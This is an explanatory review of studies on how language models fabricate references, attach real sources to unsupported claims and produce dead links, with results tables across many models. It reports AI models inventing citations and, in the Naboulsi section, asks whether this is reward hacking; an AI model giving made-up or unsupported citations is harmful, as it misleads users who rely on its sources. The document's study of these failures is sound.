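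They suggest that the way models store information may be the cause. A database keeps the fields of a record together, while a neural network spreads what it learns across billions of numbers and has to rebuild the record each time. They prove a general version of this point with an older kind of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. Such a model has no way to determine whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind" when the "she" or "he" came earlier in the sentence. If both endings are equally common, it gets at least half of them wrong, however much text it is trained on. It is a conjecture that modern models get references wrong for a similar reason.

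The form of a reference makes the problem worse. Its layout is regular, so a model learns it almost perfectly. Authors, journals and topics recur, so a model can fill every field with something suitable, and invented references tend to favour prominent authors. Only the exact combination is rare. Suppose the engineer asks for a paper on seepage under embankments, and the model has narrowed the possibilities to 20 authors, 10 journals and 10 years. Any of the 2,000 combinations would look right to someone who doesn't know the paper, and models seldom make spelling mistakes that would reveal the error.

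Some citation fields are more arbitrary than others. A model could often work out a journal's volume number from the year, but nothing in a title determines a paper's identifier. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) summarises earlier findings that fit this pattern. Among citations to real works, the title is the most accurate field and the identifier the least. Volume and page numbers are also often wrong, so models don't always work out the volume from the year.

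Rao and Callison-Burch's own test suggests that models sometimes get a whole record wrong, not just one field. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for full references to 931 papers, giving them each paper's title and authors and leaving web search on. The models got 83.6% of the fields right and 50.9% of the references completely right. Each reference had about eight fields, so if the errors had been independent, only about 23% of the references would have been completely right. The errors were instead concentrated in some of the references. In one common pattern, they found, the author, title and venue were all wrong at once, as if the model had substituted another paper.

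There is also evidence that models are less accurate about less well-known papers. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a 2025 study by Niimi, in which accuracy rose with the logarithm of a paper's citation count, so going from 10 citations to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. In their own test, accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. They take this as a sign that models rely on memory even when they can search. The gap may also be partly because search engines hadn't yet indexed the newest papers, which is how they explain a similar drop between papers from 2025 and 2026.

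### Asking the model who wrote the paper

If a model has invented a paper, it has no stored list of authors for it. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) uses this to look for fabricated references without consulting outside sources.

The researchers tried both direct questions, which ask the model about the reference itself, and indirect ones. For the indirect questions, they take a title the model has produced and ask the same model several times who wrote it. They then use a second prompt to estimate how far the lists of authors overlap. Similar lists suggest that the paper was in the model's training data, while different lists suggest that the model is making up names each time. The paper on thermoelastic metamaterials that Fan and colleagues invented for their quiz would be a good test of this method, because a model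 that didn't decline would have to invent the names for every answer.

Agrawal and colleagues found that models, including GPT-4, often gave inconsistent authors for invented references and often named the right authors for real ones. The models therefore produced many fabricated references despite already having the information needed to catch them. Kalai's three birthdays show the same pattern, as does the experiment with two SimpleQA answers, where disagreement between the answers identified many of the errors.

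The test needs some randomness and a fresh conversation for each question. At a temperature of zero, a model would give the same invented authors nearly every time, and within one conversation it could copy its earlier answer. The test can still reject a real reference if the model gives an obscure paper's title correctly but can't name its authors. It can also accept an invented reference if the model attaches the same famous name to the title every time. Claude Opus 4.5 still got 20% of the SimpleQA questions wrong when its two answers had to agree.

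### Signals of familiarity inside a model

Researchers have also looked for this knowledge in the model's internal activity. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) broke down the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, into features, which are patterns that tend to respond to one recognisable thing. One group of features was active by default when a user asked a question, and made the model more likely to decline to answer. Features that responded to familiar names suppressed this group.

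The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays. It recognised the name, its tendency to decline faded, and it answered "basketball". When they asked the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, it declined. They then switched on the "known" features while the model was answering about Batkin, and it replied that he played chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the answer.

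This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar to the model but the requested fact is missing. When the researchers asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The familiar name had apparently switched off the model's tendency to decline, even though it couldn't recall a suitable paper. This may be why models in Fan and colleagues' experiment gave more wrong answers about obscure works than about invented ones.

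In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues found similar signals for known and unknown names in another family of models, Google's Gemma. They could make a model refuse to answer by strengthening the "unknown" signal, or hallucinate by strengthening the "known" one. It isn't known whether these signals account for most invented references in today's much larger models. Anthropic's examples were few and chosen by hand, and its method captures only part of what happens inside a model.

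### Real sources attached to the wrong claims

Familiarity and guessing can explain why a model cites a reference that doesn't exist, but not why it cites a real source that doesn't support its claim. In the second case, the model has found the source and may even have the text in its context window.

A model may write an answer from memory and then look for a source to go with it. Wallat and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. In their terms, a citation is correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the model used the source to produce the statement. In their experiment, up to 57% of the citations were not faithful.

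An unfaithful citation, meaning one to a source the model did not base its answer on, may still be correct. Suppose a model has learned from its training data that embankments are usually inspected once a year. It writes that in its answer, then cites page 40 of the engineer's report because the page is about inspections. If page 40 requires a yearly inspection, the citation passes every check. If it says this city requires one every six months, the answer is wrong and the citation makes it look verified. Answering from memory and adding a citation afterwards is most likely to cause errors where a document departs from common practice, and people often read a document to find those departures.

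The other possibility is that the model has learned a paper's reference but not its contents. Fan and colleagues found that models often cite a suitable source and then invent details that the source doesn't support, and that this remained common with web search. A paper's title and abstract may appear on dozens of web pages, while a figure from its fourth table may appear only in the paper itself, perhaps behind a paywall. The once-seen rule would then fit the contents of papers much better than the references to them. This is a conjecture, since outsiders can't count how often a given table appeared in a commercial model's training text. It would explain why a model can give a paper's authors, year and journal correctly and still get its main result wrong.

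## Experiments that ask models for references

The most direct way to find out how often a model invents references is to ask for some and look each one up. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers in April 2023 on 42 broad topics, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge, with at least five scholarly sources each. They could find no trace of 55% of the works GPT-3.5 cited and 18% of those GPT-4 cited. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had a substantive error, such as a wrong year. About 62% of GPT-4's references were therefore both real and free of substantive errors (0.82 × 0.76). The models nearly always attributed invented articles to real journals, so a familiar journal title was no sign that a reference was genuine.

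Later studies still quote these figures, but both models are long out of date, and newer tests cover far more models and fields.

### The newest models tested

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models released between March 2023 and May 2026, without web search. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it. The models also had to give either the paper's number in PubMed, a medical database, or its DOI, a permanent code for a publication.

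Across all 26 models, 55% of the responses were fabricated. The rate was 35% for the five models first released in 2026 and 98% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10%, but it declined 52% of the requests, and 21% of the references it did give were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, seldom declined and fabricated 13%, so it ranks higher than Opus 4.8 if only the references given are counted.

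Finding a real paper was easier than describing it correctly:

| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors right, among those | Right in every field, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

The most common mistake was inventing the co-authors after naming the first author correctly. In references with a working identifier, journals and years were right more than 95% of the time, so a reader who checked only those two details would have missed most of the errors.

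The passages may have been unusually hard to find references for. In 50 of the 69, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was a published fabrication, so for some of them there may be no real paper that supports the claim. The prompt also asked for a complete reference, which a model may be less likely to decline than a vague request for sources.

No detailed results of this kind seem to exist yet for models released since May 2026, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Губайловский reports in a Russian news article, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, that Stanford researchers found the newest models hardly ever cite works that don't exist. That would be a large improvement on the rates above, but a news summary is weak evidence, and the result would depend heavily on whether the models could search.

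### Lists that a model must fill

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science. Fabrication rates ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan A13B.

The prompt named a field and a representative paper, then required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references in a fixed format, with no explanations or apologies. A model that could recall only six suitable papers was not allowed to stop there. The rates therefore measure how models behave when they must fill a list, which is a harsher test than most real requests. List length had no consistent effect on the rates, so even ten references may have been more than some models could recall.

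A program searched for each title in a computer science index, Google Scholar and then the open web. It accepted a reference if the title was more than 90% similar to that of a real work, and ignored errors in the authors, year and journal. When the researchers checked 400 of the rejected references by hand, they agreed with the program on 392, so overly strict matching can't explain the high rates.

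Half the requests had online search and step-by-step reasoning switched on. The table gives the share of references that were fabricated.

| Model | All requests | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% | 14.7% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 42.5% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
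| Grok 4 Fast | 80.0% | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| Hunyuan A13B | 94.9% | 95.3% | 94.6% |

Search barely helped any of these models, and GPT-5 did much worse with it, but this is poor evidence that search is useless. Xu and colleagues accessed the models through an intermediary, OpenRouter, and used its settings to turn on search instead of using each company's own search tools. They turned on search and reasoning together, so we can't tell which one affected GPT-5. The prompt also told the models to answer from their knowledge of the field, and some may have done that instead of searching.

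*Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a small test in cardiology, had very different results. None of the tools, including ChatGPT-5, fabricated a reference in lists of up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 fabricated ten references, or 17%. All ten came after the eleventh item on a list, and nine were on one emerging topic. Apparently, a model with search can still invent references when it runs out of real papers. An engineer who wants sources on seepage under embankments would do better to ask for "up to ten" than for "twenty".

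Giving models a set of papers to choose from removes nearly all of the problem. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), which tested this, on average at most 1.2% of any model's citations matched none of the papers it was shown, and the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 0.36%.

### Recent papers and unfamiliar subjects

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models on requests for references, covering about 100 topics in four academic fields. Each model received the same requests three times, without web search. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest failure rate, with 56.8% of its references failing the check, and GPT-5 mini had the lowest, at 11.4%. Naser chose mostly small and mid-sized models and left out flagships such as Claude Opus.

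Half the requests were for the most important papers on a topic and half were for significant advances since 2020. The failure rate was 55.0% for important papers and 74.1% for recent ones, and every model did worse on the recent ones. Both rates are well above the average for the whole study, which works out at 42%, probably because the overall figures include another task, in which the models picked five papers from a supplied list. If so, the overall figures of 11.4% and 56.8% understate how often these models get references wrong from memory.

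Xu and colleagues found an even steeper pattern by date. About 28% of the references that models dated to 2000 were fabricated, compared with 99% of those dated to 2025. Part of the reason is that a model can't have learned about papers that came out after its training. But an invented paper has no true date, so the pattern also reflects which years models tend to give the papers they invent. Naser's comparison is better evidence that recent work is harder, because the request changed and not just the date in the answer.

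The failure rate also varies by subject. In Naser's test, it was 27% for language processing and AI, 39% for biomedicine, 42% for climate and environmental science, and 50% for structural engineering. Naser suggests that AI researchers put most of their papers online for free, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals, so less of their work appears in training data. Differences can be just as large within one discipline. DeepSeek V3.1, the best model in GhostCite, fabricated 2.6% of its references in computer vision and 52.5% in the catch-all category for other computer science.

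Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, looked for the same effect across three mental disorders. In June 2025, they asked GPT-4o for two literature reviews on each disorder, one general and one on digital treatments. Depression is the best known and most studied of the three, and body dysmorphic disorder is the least known and studied.

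| Disorder | Fabricated, general review | Fabricated, digital treatments | Fabricated, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 29% |

The less familiar disorders had many more fabricated references. Details suffered too: 64% of the real references on depression were free of errors, but only 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder. (The paper's abstract gives 59% for the latter, which conflicts with the count of 10 out of 34 in its results.)

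Narrower requests had no consistent effect on fabrication. The specialised review had the higher share of fabricated references for binge eating disorder and the lower share for body dysmorphic disorder. Each combination of disorder and request was tested with only one review, so either result could be peculiar to that answer. The statistical tests also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they treat all 176 references as independent when they come from only six answers. The difference between disorders does, however, fit what Naser and Xu and colleagues found with far more references.

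Many of GPT-4o's fabricated references also came with a DOI, and 21 of those 33 DOIs opened a real but unrelated article. A working link therefore doesn't prove that a reference is real. The title on the linked page also has to match the title in the reference.

### Do models cite when nobody asks?

Naser gave ten models a control prompt that told them not to cite specific papers or authors, and they produced no citations in 3,030 responses. Naser concludes from this that models fabricate references only when a prompt asks for them. The result shows that models can follow an instruction not to cite, but it isn't evidence of what they do when a user doesn't mention sources at all.

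Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested twelve open-weight models on 900 questions about US federal court cases, scientific papers and medical research. A third of the questions had no real source to find. When given a neutral prompt that neither asked for citations nor forbade them, the models included a citation in 68% of their responses. This shows that models do cite without a separate instruction. However, the questions often asked about a particular work, so 68% is a poor estimate of how often models cite in ordinary conversation.

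Among models that had been through post-training, the estimated share of responses with a bad citation rose from 34% under the neutral prompt to 74% when the prompt asked for at least two academic citations. Naboulsi counts a citation as bad if the work doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. Some of the increase arises because a response with more citations has more chances to contain a bad one. Longer answers don't explain the increase, because a prompt that asked for a similarly long answer without mentioning sources gave a rate 28 points lower. The size of the increase depends on how the citations were checked. Under the study's original procedure, which Naboulsi later corrected, the share rose from 32% to 57%.

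Another prompt told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, an instruction users can easily add to their own prompts. Of the responses to it, 32% contained a citation, less than half the share under the neutral prompt.

The base models, which had no post-training, seldom cited anything. Naboulsi asks whether rewards in post-training teach models to fake sources, and concludes that this is possible but not proven. Most of the rise in bad citations came while models were learning to imitate example answers, before any training with rewards. That timing fits a more ordinary explanation at least as well, which is that post-training teaches models to do what the user asks, so they try to supply references whether or not they know any.

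### Real papers with wrong details

Rao and Callison-Burch studied records in BibTeX, a format many researchers use to store references. Each request named a real paper, so the study measures only errors of detail. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash searched the web in 97% of cases, yet only about half of their references were completely right. The table shows how often each field was wrong or missing. In it, popular papers are highly cited ones from 2010 to 2022, and recent papers are from 2025 and 2026.

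| Field | All papers | Popular papers | Recent papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 8.9% | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| Year | 11.7% | 1.3% | 33.0% |
| Journal or conference | 12.4% | 2.6% | 33.0% |
| Volume | 16.7% | 10.2% | 42.8% |
| Title | 19.4% | 9.4% | 28.4% |
| Pages | 22.5% | 6.8% | 58.6% |
| DOI | 24.5% | 10.0% | 47.8% |
| Issue number | 28.0% | 25.9% | 40.7% |

Most of these errors are less serious than a fabricated paper. About 10% of all fields were missing and 6% were wrong. Titles had many errors even though the prompt supplied them, mostly small differences in wording or formatting. Of the references with at least one error, 65% had only one or two faulty fields. Clear cases of substitution, in which three or more fields came from another paper, were rare (14 out of 1,372).

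The 91% accuracy figure for authors is lenient because only the first author's surname had to match. When all the surnames had to match, accuracy fell to 80%. The model sometimes invented or swapped names, but more often it left some out or used another accepted spelling.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested a remedy, a small program called clibib. Given a DOI or web address, it fetches the publisher's own record of the paper through Zotero, a free reference manager, so no model has to write the details. They tried it in two ways:

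- GPT-5 and Claude could call clibib while they searched. Field accuracy rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but 4.8% of the fields that had been right became wrong or went missing.
- All three models first wrote a reference, then received the clibib record and corrected their draft against it. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 91.5%, completely correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of the correct fields got worse.

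Separating the search from the correction seems sensible, but the second result overstates how well the method works. The researchers' software looked up each paper by the web address or DOI in their test data, and a user who relies on the model to find the paper wouldn't have that information. They had also built much of the answer key with clibib, so the tool's records were likely to match it. The first result is closer to what a user could expect, and the share of completely correct references still rose from 46% to 69% for GPT-5 and from 53% to 70% for Claude. Clibib can't correct a reference if it is given the wrong paper to look up.

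### One reference, several verdicts

GPT-5 fabricated 51% of its references in GhostCite. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a test on orthopaedic guidelines, the default version of ChatGPT-5 fabricated 7% (195 of 2,736). The subjects, prompts and product versions differed, and two studies can also classify the same reference differently.

Suppose the engineer asks for a paper on seepage, and the model gives the exact title of a real one. But it lists a different study's authors, the wrong year and a DOI that belongs to a third paper.

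*Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli, 2024) counts a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year are wrong. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) grades each reference from 0 (correct) to 3 (fabricated). Naser gives each reference up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and requires 80 to pass.

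| Study | Rule | Verdict on the seepage reference |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The title matches a real work | Valid |
| Topaz and colleagues | The title is real, but the identifier leads elsewhere | Partial match |
| Seifi and Seyfi | A real work with a wrong author or year | Major error, not fabricated |
| Naser | 60 points out of 100 | Hallucinated |
| Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli | Two of three key details are wrong | Hallucinated |
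| Walters and Wilder | Title and authors must both nearly match | Fabricated |
| Naboulsi | A real title with another work's authors | Fabricated |

If the year had been right, the reference would have scored 80 under Naser's rule and passed. Naboulsi would still call it fabricated because no work with that title and those authors exists. That reasoning is sound, but a reader can find the paper in seconds by searching for its title. The looser rules suit someone who wants to find the source, while the stricter ones suit an editor who has to print the reference.

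Naser also reports what happens when the pass mark drops from 80 to 65:

| Model | Failed at 80 | Failed at 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| All ten models | 41.7% | 17.4% |

(The last row is calculated from the counts for each model.) The looser mark more than halves the overall rate and moves Llama 4 Maverick ahead of GPT-5 nano. It probably also gives a more accurate measure of fabrication. When another model searched the web for 75 of the references that scored between 65 and 79, it found that 71 were real. Most of the references that the headline rates count as hallucinated therefore appear to be real papers with wrong details.

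Seifi and Seyfi's grades show the same effect in a single set of 300 references on the intensive care of brain injuries and strokes. In March 2026, they asked three models, with search switched off, for papers from 2020 or later. Two specialists checked every reference.

| Model | Any error | Major error or fabricated | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 44% | 27% |
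| Grok-4 | 73% | 66% | 50% |

GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 have almost the same error rate if every typo counts, but Grok-4 invented nearly twice as many papers. With only ten topics, even that difference could be due to chance. Seifi and Seyfi use "hallucination" for the first column, so their headline rate for all three models together is 55%, although only 28% of the references were fabricated.

News reports can further blur the distinction between fabricated references and real ones with mistakes. In the GPT-4o experiment, Linardon and colleagues found that 20% of the references were fabricated. The figure rises to 56% only when it includes real papers cited with any mistake, even a wrong page number. Mallett (2025) headlined an article on the experiment *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time*.

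## Citations produced with web search

A model with web search gives far fewer bad references, because the search supplies the addresses of real pages and the model doesn't have to remember them. Fan and colleagues found that when Claude Opus 4.5 answered questions about scientific research from memory, 38.6% of its claims had a reference that didn't exist or had a wrong detail. With search, the figure was 7.0%. But some links still lead nowhere, and many more lead to pages that don't support the claim.

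### Links that don't open

Many dead links once led to real pages. Pew Research Center found in 2024 that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 were no longer accessible. Rao and colleagues therefore count a dead link as invented only if the Wayback Machine has no copy of the page. In April 2026, they published results for ten systems from 2025 or earlier. They used the systems' existing answers to the 100 research tasks in DeepResearch Bench, a public test in English and Chinese.

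| System | Links | Didn't open | Apparently invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
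| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

So 5% to 18% of a system's links didn't open, and 3% to 13% had apparently never existed. The range leaves out 13 other systems for which Rao and colleagues had no reliable data, including three whose links all looked invented. (The links in the table add up to 23,269. The paper's total of 53,090 probably includes the excluded systems.)

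Deep research agents did worse overall, with 10.7% of their links apparently invented, against 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. But there were only two agents, and Google's supplied nearly three-quarters of their links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than any of OpenAI's ordinary search models, while Google's had nearly three times the rate of the same Gemini model with ordinary search. How a company builds its agent seems to matter more than whether the product is an agent. Rao and colleagues suggest that Google's agent may blend parts of the addresses it has retrieved, and that OpenAI's may be limited to pages it has opened, but outsiders can't check either explanation.

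The four OpenAI search models produced about 109 dead links, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models wrote the addresses without retrieving the pages. That may be right, but some of the dead links should have been to real pages that had since gone offline. The lack of archived copies could also have a technical cause, such as a tracking code in the addresses that stopped the archive from matching them.

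Rao and colleagues' rates of invented links could be too high or too low, although the researchers describe them as lower bounds. They argue that they kept doubtful links, such as those to sites that block automated checks, out of the dead count. But when they opened 600 doubtful links in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked, so this caution hid few dead links. Real pages that the archive missed count as invented, which raises the rates. Some sites also return a normal page even for a wrong address, so invented links to them count as working, and this lowers the rates.

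### Broken links by field

In a second test, Rao and colleagues gave three newer models 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. Of the 168,021 links they collected, 8.2% didn't open. The table shows the rates for some of the fields.

| Field | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare and medicine | 17.4% | 7.1% | 5.3% |
| Psychology | 14.7% | 8.6% | 4.6% |
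| Theology | 11.3% | 11.7% | 10.2% |
| History | 6.8% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Engineering and technology | 6.0% | 7.2% | 2.5% |
| Business | 5.0% | 6.6% | 3.0% |
| All fields | 9.4% | 8.5% | 4.2% |

More than one in six of Claude's healthcare links failed. Rao and colleagues suggest that medical sites often move or remove pages as guidelines change, but that doesn't explain why the other two models had far fewer dead links in the same field.

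Claude's 17.4% is also weak evidence that the model invents medical sources. The links in this test came from the records that each company's search tool returns with an answer, not from the answer's text. At least some were probably search results that the model never cited. A dead link in such a list suggests an out-of-date search index more than an invented source, and Rao and colleagues don't separate stale links from invented ones.

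The ranking of the models is also less certain because it depends on how Reddit links are counted. GPT-5.1 had 15,273 links to the discussion site, 18% of its total. Reddit restricts automated checks, so Rao and colleagues tried some of these links by hand and then counted all of them as working. Excluding them raises GPT-5.1's rate of non-working links from 8.5% to 10.4%, which is worse than Claude's.

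A longer list of links gives an engineer more to check but no more reason to trust each link. GPT-5.1 supplied 46 links per question and Gemini 11, but Gemini's links were about half as likely to be dead.

Automated checks can't always tell whether a cited page exists. Between 7% and 17% of each model's links returned the "forbidden" code, mostly from academic publishers, and in architecture the share was 21% to 25%. Nearly all of these pages turned out to exist when opened in a real browser, so a link that a checking program has rejected is still worth clicking. When models could test their own links before answering, the share of dead ones fell below 1%.

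### Real pages that don't support the claim

Once a link opens, someone still has to read the page. Fan and colleagues automated this step in HALLUHARD, published in February 2026. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One question is how survival analysis, a statistical method, handles people whose outcome nobody observed. The model under test answers with citations, a second model generates a natural follow-up question, and the exchange continues until the first model has given three answers.

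A judge model then checks up to five claims from each answer against their cited sources. A claim fails if any detail of the reference is wrong or the source supports only part of the claim. Models seldom cite sources for code, so a whole programming answer fails if it uses a package or function that doesn't exist. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues scored 100 conversations in each of the first three subjects and all 200 in programming.

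| Model | Average | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | 53.8% | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning) with search | 38.2% | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

Web search cut Opus 4.5's average failure rate from 60% to 30%. Without search, GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate, at 53.8%, and GPT-5 nano had the highest, at 85%. The results exclude Gemini with search because the judge couldn't open the links it returned.

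Even in the best result, three in ten cited claims failed, but the questions were hard. Half of the research questions came from papers with between 5 and 30 citations, and a claim that was only mostly right counted as a failure. Both models are about a year old, so current ones may do better.

On the research questions, checking only that a source exists misses most of the faulty claims. Suppose the engineer collects 100 claims of this kind from Opus 4.5 with search and looks up every reference, but doesn't read any of them. About 30 of the claims are faulty and only 7 have a faulty reference, so the engineer finds at most about a quarter of the failures. The engineer may find fewer, because some of the 7 may cite a real work with a wrong detail, which would pass a check for existence. The other 23 faulty claims have correct references, so even if a perfect reference check removed all 7,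 about a quarter of the remaining claims would be unsupported.

The same check would be even less useful with GPT-5.2. About 53 of its 100 claims would be faulty, and 6 would have a bad reference. The engineer would catch one failure in eight, and nearly half of the remaining claims would be wrong or only partly supported.

The gap between the two models may come more from the sources they cited than from how well they read them. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus cited more encyclopaedic sources, which are easier to open. An engineer choosing a material for a flood wall might still want the original paper, even if a model is more likely to describe an encyclopaedia entry correctly.

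In law, research and medicine, the failure rate rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes, since each new answer takes in the whole conversation so far. They found that in the research conversations without search, GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 wrong references from the first answer (20%), and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%). Repetition can therefore explain only a small part of Opus's later errors. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, because they asked for more detail. In programming, where conversations tended to narrow from a whole program to a single function, the failure rate fell.

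### Legal and medical questions

Search helped least with law. GPT-5.2's failure rate was about 2 points higher with search, a difference that could easily be chance. One reason may be that models already remember well-known court cases fairly well. In HALLUHARD, when answering from memory, both models failed far less often in law than in research or medicine. Rao and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues, in which models made the fewest errors about the US Supreme Court and the most about district courts, whose decisions attract much less discussion. If models do remember famous cases, search has less to add on them, but lawyers most need help with obscure judgments.

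Extended reasoning reduced GPT-5.2's failure rate on legal answers more than search did. Without search, the rate fell from 46.4% with reasoning off to 25.7% at the highest setting, though it was higher at the medium setting (33.5%) than at the low one (28.8%). Opus 4.5's failure rate stayed at about 45% at every reasoning setting, so more reasoning doesn't guarantee better citations.

Most of these legal questions came from *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2025 study of commercial legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues. In one, a mechanic is on trial for assault, and the question is whether a witness may repeat what the mechanic said the night before about plans to visit a distant city. An answer can state the rule correctly and still fail if it cites the wrong page or year. The standard is strict because a judge or opposing lawyer needs to be able to find the cited passage.

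Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup, a system for checking medical citations, and found that only 40% to 70% of the web addresses models gave were valid when the models had no web access. They concluded that models with search avoid inventing addresses. Rao and colleagues dispute this as a general rule, because they found apparently invented links from every search system they tested. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because the two studies used different models and subjects, and some of the links Rao and colleagues counted as invented may be real pages that the archive missed.

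A medical claim can be wrong even when its link works. In HALLUHARD, 29% of Opus 4.5's claims about medical guidelines failed with web search, as did 49% of GPT-5.2's. A clinician who follows the link for a failed claim may well find a genuine guideline that recommends something slightly different from what the model said.

### Long reports from research agents

Deep research agents write much longer answers, and estimates of their citation quality vary widely. Rao and colleagues summarise DeepResearch Bench's own results, in which the cited page supported the claim for 78% of OpenAI Deep Research's citations and 94% of those from Claude with search. Scores were lower on DRACO, a 2026 test with 100 tasks that people had given to the search company Perplexity. The best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy, the two areas where the systems were weakest.

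Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PwC published lower figures in May 2026. They built a research agent, ran it with 14 models and checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Link opened | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
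| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Nearly all the links opened, which suggests that dead links are less of a problem with these newer models, at least in this agent. But a working link to a relevant page was poor evidence that the claim was right. With GPT-5.4, 94% of citations led to a page on the right topic, but only 48% led to a page that supported the facts. Clicking on a few links and skimming the headings would not reveal this problem.

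Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points lower than Opus 4.5 on support, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points lower than GPT-5.2. These scores may be based on fewer reports than stated. Onweller and colleagues say there were 130 questions, but the percentages of successful reports, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, fit 30 questions per model much better.

The marking was also strict, since unsettled claims counted as unsupported and one citation might have to support several sentences. The relevance judge was given only 5,000 characters (roughly 800 words) of each page. If the fact judge was given the same shortened text, it would have marked claims as unsupported when their support came later in the page. The true rates of support are therefore probably higher than those in the table, though by how much is unclear.

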